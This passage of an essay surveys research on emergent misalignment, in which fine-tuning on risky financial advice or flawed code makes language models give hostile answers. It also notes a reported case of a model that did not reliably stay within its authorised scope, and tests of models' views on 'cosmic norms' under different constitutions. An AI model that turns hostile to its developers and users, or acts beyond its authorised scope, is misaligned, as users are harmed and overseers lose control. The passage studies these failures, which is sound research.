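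Researchers have since produced the same effect with other training data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers (ones that go against what its developers and users would want) from 0% to 40.7%.

More capable models are not necessarily less prone to becoming misaligned when trained on a new task. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently, but both came from families with more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Across the models, size correlated with the severity of misalignment at 0.67. The models usually mastered the new task before their other answers became worse. By stopping training early, the researchers could mostly avoid misalignment and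 keep over 90% of the task performance, so the skill did not depend on the hostile values.

These results suggest that a real AI system can be capable without being good, as the orthogonality thesis predicts. A short course of training can turn a helpful model into a hostile one that still writes fluently and plausibly. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the usual scores depend on which judge is used and don't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability, so some bad answers may be due to lost capability. Most of these tests also record what models write, which may differ from what they would do.

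Emergent misalignment also gives some support to the idea that values are connected. Training a model to write flawed code made its behaviour worse in other areas, which would not have happened if its values were separate habits. One explanation is that models learn many characters from human writing, including villains, and the training strengthens one of the villains. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before the training partly predicts which answers will become worse. This fits the idea that the training brings out something already there, although researchers still dispute the cause.

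If Heylighen is right that models absorb the values in human texts, they also absorb the values of torturers. Training a model to be kind might spread to its other behaviour as widely as hostile training does, which would help weaker minds if developers included them in that training. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is a further sign that greater capability does not by itself bring better conduct.

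### What models say about cosmic norms

Models can also answer questions about the norms that Bostrom thinks a cosmic host might have. In early tests from 2026, a researcher tried to steer several models' views on these norms by giving them different constitutions, or written principles to follow. Models from different families settled on different positions. They also put human interests at the centre, and the constitutions did not easily change this.

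If capable minds were converging on an ethics for the whole cosmos, we might expect their values to depend less on who developed them and to give humans no special place. But today's models learned from humans and work for them, so their answers are poor evidence about what an alien civilisation would think. Developers who want to protect people may also welcome a model that resists attempts to make it stop putting humans first. Such a model could be much less protective of hens or simulated minds, whose interests may conflict with ours.
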